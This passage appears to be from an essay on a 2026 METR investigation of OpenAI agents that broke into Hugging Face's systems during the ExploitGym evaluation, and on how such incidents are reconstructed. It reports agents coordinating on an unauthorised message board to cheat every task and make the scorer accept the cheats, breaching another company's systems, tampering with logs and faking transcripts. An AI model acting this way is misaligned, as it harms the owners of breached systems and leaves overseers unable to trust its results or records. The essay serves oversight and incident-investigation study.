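In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct a real incident from such records. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

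Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days working together on how to make the scoring program accept the cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Nobody could have inferred that motive from the break-in alone, because an attempt to steal data would have looked much the same.

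The records also showed differences between agents whose actions looked alike. One agent that took no part in the plan had written "This is malicious" about another agent's activity, in a passage quoted in the comments on the *Brief independent investigation*. Without that text, it would have looked the same as an agent that had never noticed the plan.

But the agents had also tried to tamper with logs, and 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fakes. If fakes were spread at random, someone who read ten transcripts would have had a 52 per cent chance of reading at least one fake. Investigators need to check transcripts against something the agents could not write to, such as network traffic or the state of the machines attacked. But noze goes too far in concluding that a transcript is not evidence, since the investigators did detect the fakes.

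Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each takes 194 hours, so an investigator has to sample them, search them or have another model read them. The last option has every weakness of automated monitors. A motive inferred from the agents' messages is also open to the same doubts as one inferred from any other chain of thought. It is more credible here because many agents wrote to one another about the scoring program for days and acted accordingly, which would be hard to explain as a justification added afterwards.

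The investigation depended on OpenAI for access. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the company had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. One commenter on the report still objected to the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Most of the evidence from this period also depends on access granted by developers. METR had begun to develop its own monitorability tests by January 2026, but outsiders need a new model's raw chain of thought to run them. Apollo had Astra's raw chain of thought on two of its three days with the model and never had GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it could not compare how often the two models wrote that they were being tested.
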